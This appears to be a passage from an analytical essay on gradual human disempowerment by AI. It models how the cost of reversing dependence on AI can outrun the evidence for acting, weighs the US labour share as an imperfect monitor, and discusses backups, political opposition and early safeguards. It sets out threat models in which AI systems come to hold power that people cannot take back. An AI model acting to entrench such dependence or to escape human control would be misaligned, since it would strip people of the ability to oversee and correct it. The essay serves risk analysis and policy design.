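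People normally use one social system to correct another, for example by electing a government that restrains companies. Feedback between these systems could weaken this remedy. Suppose AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes. The government then has a reason to favour them over voters, so it loosens the rules on replacing workers with AI, which makes its revenue depend on AI even more. If AI also writes most of the news and advice that voters read, a campaign to reverse this has to reach them mostly through AI products.

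Human influence could start to decline before AI can work without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the people in those teams let the AI's judgement replace their own, and the teams still win customers, human values lose influence over the work even though people still hold the jobs.

### What a backup would have to do

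*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a possible failure set. It defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. Somebody still has to judge which kinds of influence matter, and whose. The second condition is also hard to observe, because knowing whether influence could be restored requires predicting how a whole society would respond to the attempt.

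The backup would have to return work and decisions to people, which is much harder than stopping an AI. Suppose AI has run a country's tax office for ten years and the old staff have retired. Switching off the AI would stop the government from collecting taxes. A working backup would need trained people ready to take over, and someone would have to keep paying them through the years when the AI did the work.

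### When costs grow faster than evidence

A model with invented numbers shows how the last chance to act can pass unnoticed. Suppose that reversing a country's dependence on AI would cost 1% of annual national income today, and that the country can afford at most 6%. The cost grows by 3% a month as skills fade and more businesses come to rely on AI, so after t months it is 1.03ᵗ% of annual national income. It is 5.9% in month 60 and 6.1% in month 61, so month 60 is the point of no return.

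The government watches an indicator of human influence. The growing dependence lowers it by 0.05 points a month, while ordinary ups and downs typically move it by 0.25 points in either direction. The ups and downs partly cancel out, so over t months they add up to about 0.25√t points. The steady decline adds up to 0.05t, and the ratio between the two is

0.05t / (0.25√t) = 0.2√t

The government will act once the indicator has fallen by twice its typical random variation, a common standard of evidence.

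| Month | Cost of reversal (% of national income) | Average fall in the indicator | Typical random movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 36 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 19.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

On average, the evidence becomes strong enough only in month 100, when reversal costs more than three times what the country can afford. A larger fall could happen sooner by chance, but a check in month 60 would meet the standard only about one time in three. If new laws take two years to pass and carry out, the government has to decide by month 36 for them to take effect by month 60.

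The government could accept weaker evidence and act at a ratio of 1. The average fall reaches that threshold in month 25, when reversal costs only 2.1%. But an indicator with no downward trend would also fall that far by month 25 about 16% of the time, and checking every month would cause more false alarms, each of which would lead the country to give up useful AI unnecessarily.

The result depends heavily on how fast the cost grows, and nobody knows the real rate. At 1% a month instead of 3%, the point of no return is 15 years away, and the evidence arrives when reversal costs 2.7%.

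### The US labour share as a monitor

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income but acknowledge that the tipping points are unknown. Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data cited in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from production in the country, including profits.

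The article adds that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. It would be the first since 1929 but not the first on record, because the 1929 figure was 49.5%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*.

The share counts only what employers pay their employees, so it was low in 1929, when many Americans worked for themselves on farms and in shops. For the same reason, a company that turns its employees into contractors today lowers the share, even if the same people do the same work.

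The share can also rise when workers are in trouble. It rose from 49.5% in 1929 to 52.9% in 1932, during the Great Depression, and from 53.3% in 2019 to 54.6% in 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses. Both times, other kinds of income did worse than pay. A monitor that used a rising share as a sign that workers were doing better would have been wrong in both periods.

Revisions make it hard to set a precise threshold. By September 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis had lowered its estimate for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%. That 0.5-point revision is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the latest figure and 50%.

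Another official measure has the same problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of US output. In November, it put labour's share at 53.0% for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the Bureau had first estimated the second quarter at 52.9%, then lowered that to 52.8%. For 53.0% to be a record low, later revisions must have raised the second-quarter figure to at least 53.0%. A rule to act when the share fell below 53% would therefore have triggered in the summer, but by November the revised data showed no quarter below that level.

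It is also unclear how much of the decline is due to AI. This second measure fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, and had been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Most of the fall therefore came before modern AI. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) attributes the long decline to globalisation and automation, and later to a few very profitable "superstar" firms. The economist Gregory Daco, quoted in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, says the productivity gains behind the recent fall largely predate the AI boom. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) cites a research survey that found the causes overlap, so no single one easily explains the decline. If a government restricted AI in response to the decline, it might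 be addressing the wrong cause.

A falling labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer, either. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which AI can raise wages while lowering labour's share, depending on how easily it replaces workers. Hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, as the share reached its record low.

It may also be hard to predict from the early decline where labour's share will settle. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new kinds of work appear and at about 60% if new work balances the automation. A 50% threshold could therefore trigger restrictions during a temporary dip. Companies that knew about the threshold might also automate sooner to get ahead of the restrictions, just as Chinese shareholders rushed to sell before a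 trading halt.

The labour share is still worth watching, because a long fall is a reason to investigate who is losing influence and why. But it is too ambiguous to serve as a switching rule, and it covers only the economy, so culture and politics would need their own indicators.

### Who would still have the power to switch

A company that went back to human workers would risk losing business to rivals that kept using AI. The power to order a switch back would therefore have to belong to governments, probably several acting together. But a government enforces its decisions with taxes, officials and soldiers, which AI may replace. It could then depend on the same AI systems it was trying to switch away from, unlike the owner of a single agent, who can keep the off switch out of the agent's reach.

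Reversing course would also face opposition from people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers it plausible that those whose livelihoods depend on AI would form a powerful bloc to defend it. If such opposition lowers the cost that the country can bear by 1% a month in the model, the last chance to reverse course comes in month 45 instead of month 60.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares governments in this future to those that live on oil revenue and have less reason to look after their citizens. It therefore recommends passing the tax before governments lose the incentive to pass it. The paper exaggerates by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oil wealth also does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the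 case for building strong institutions early.

### Whether societies would correct course

Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who lose work or status organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

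This is a serious problem for the model above, in which nobody acts until the statistics are clear. Workers don't wait for a government indicator before they strike. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI would erode that kind of influence. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have work to withhold, so it matters a lot whether the harm becomes obvious by then.

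Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global, because institutions differ. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States. A country that kept people in important jobs could show others how to do it and help train their staff. However, competition from countries with fewer restrictions could pressure it to give up those jobs. Jedlička's own account includes lock-in, in which an early choice, such as the width of railway tracks, becomes hard to reverse once everyone has built around it.

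Early policy could keep the cost of reversal low. Kulveit and colleagues discuss measures such as taxing AI and requiring human oversight, but regard them as stopgaps that do not remove the underlying pressure to replace people. Stopgaps can still help a backup by giving it more time to act. In the model, slowing the growth of the cost of reversal from 3% to 1% a month moves the point of no return from year five to year 15.

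For example, a tax office could keep enough trained staff to run without AI, and test this by working without it for a few days each year. A legislature could let an AI system's authority to decide benefit claims expire unless members vote to renew it. Like OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts, this would require a reason to continue instead of a reason to stop. Neither measure requires anyone to know where the point of no return is, though the votes could become a formality, as permission prompts have for many users of coding agents. Both measures cost money every year whether or not the danger is real, and a government that skips them will look more efficient until it has to work without AI.
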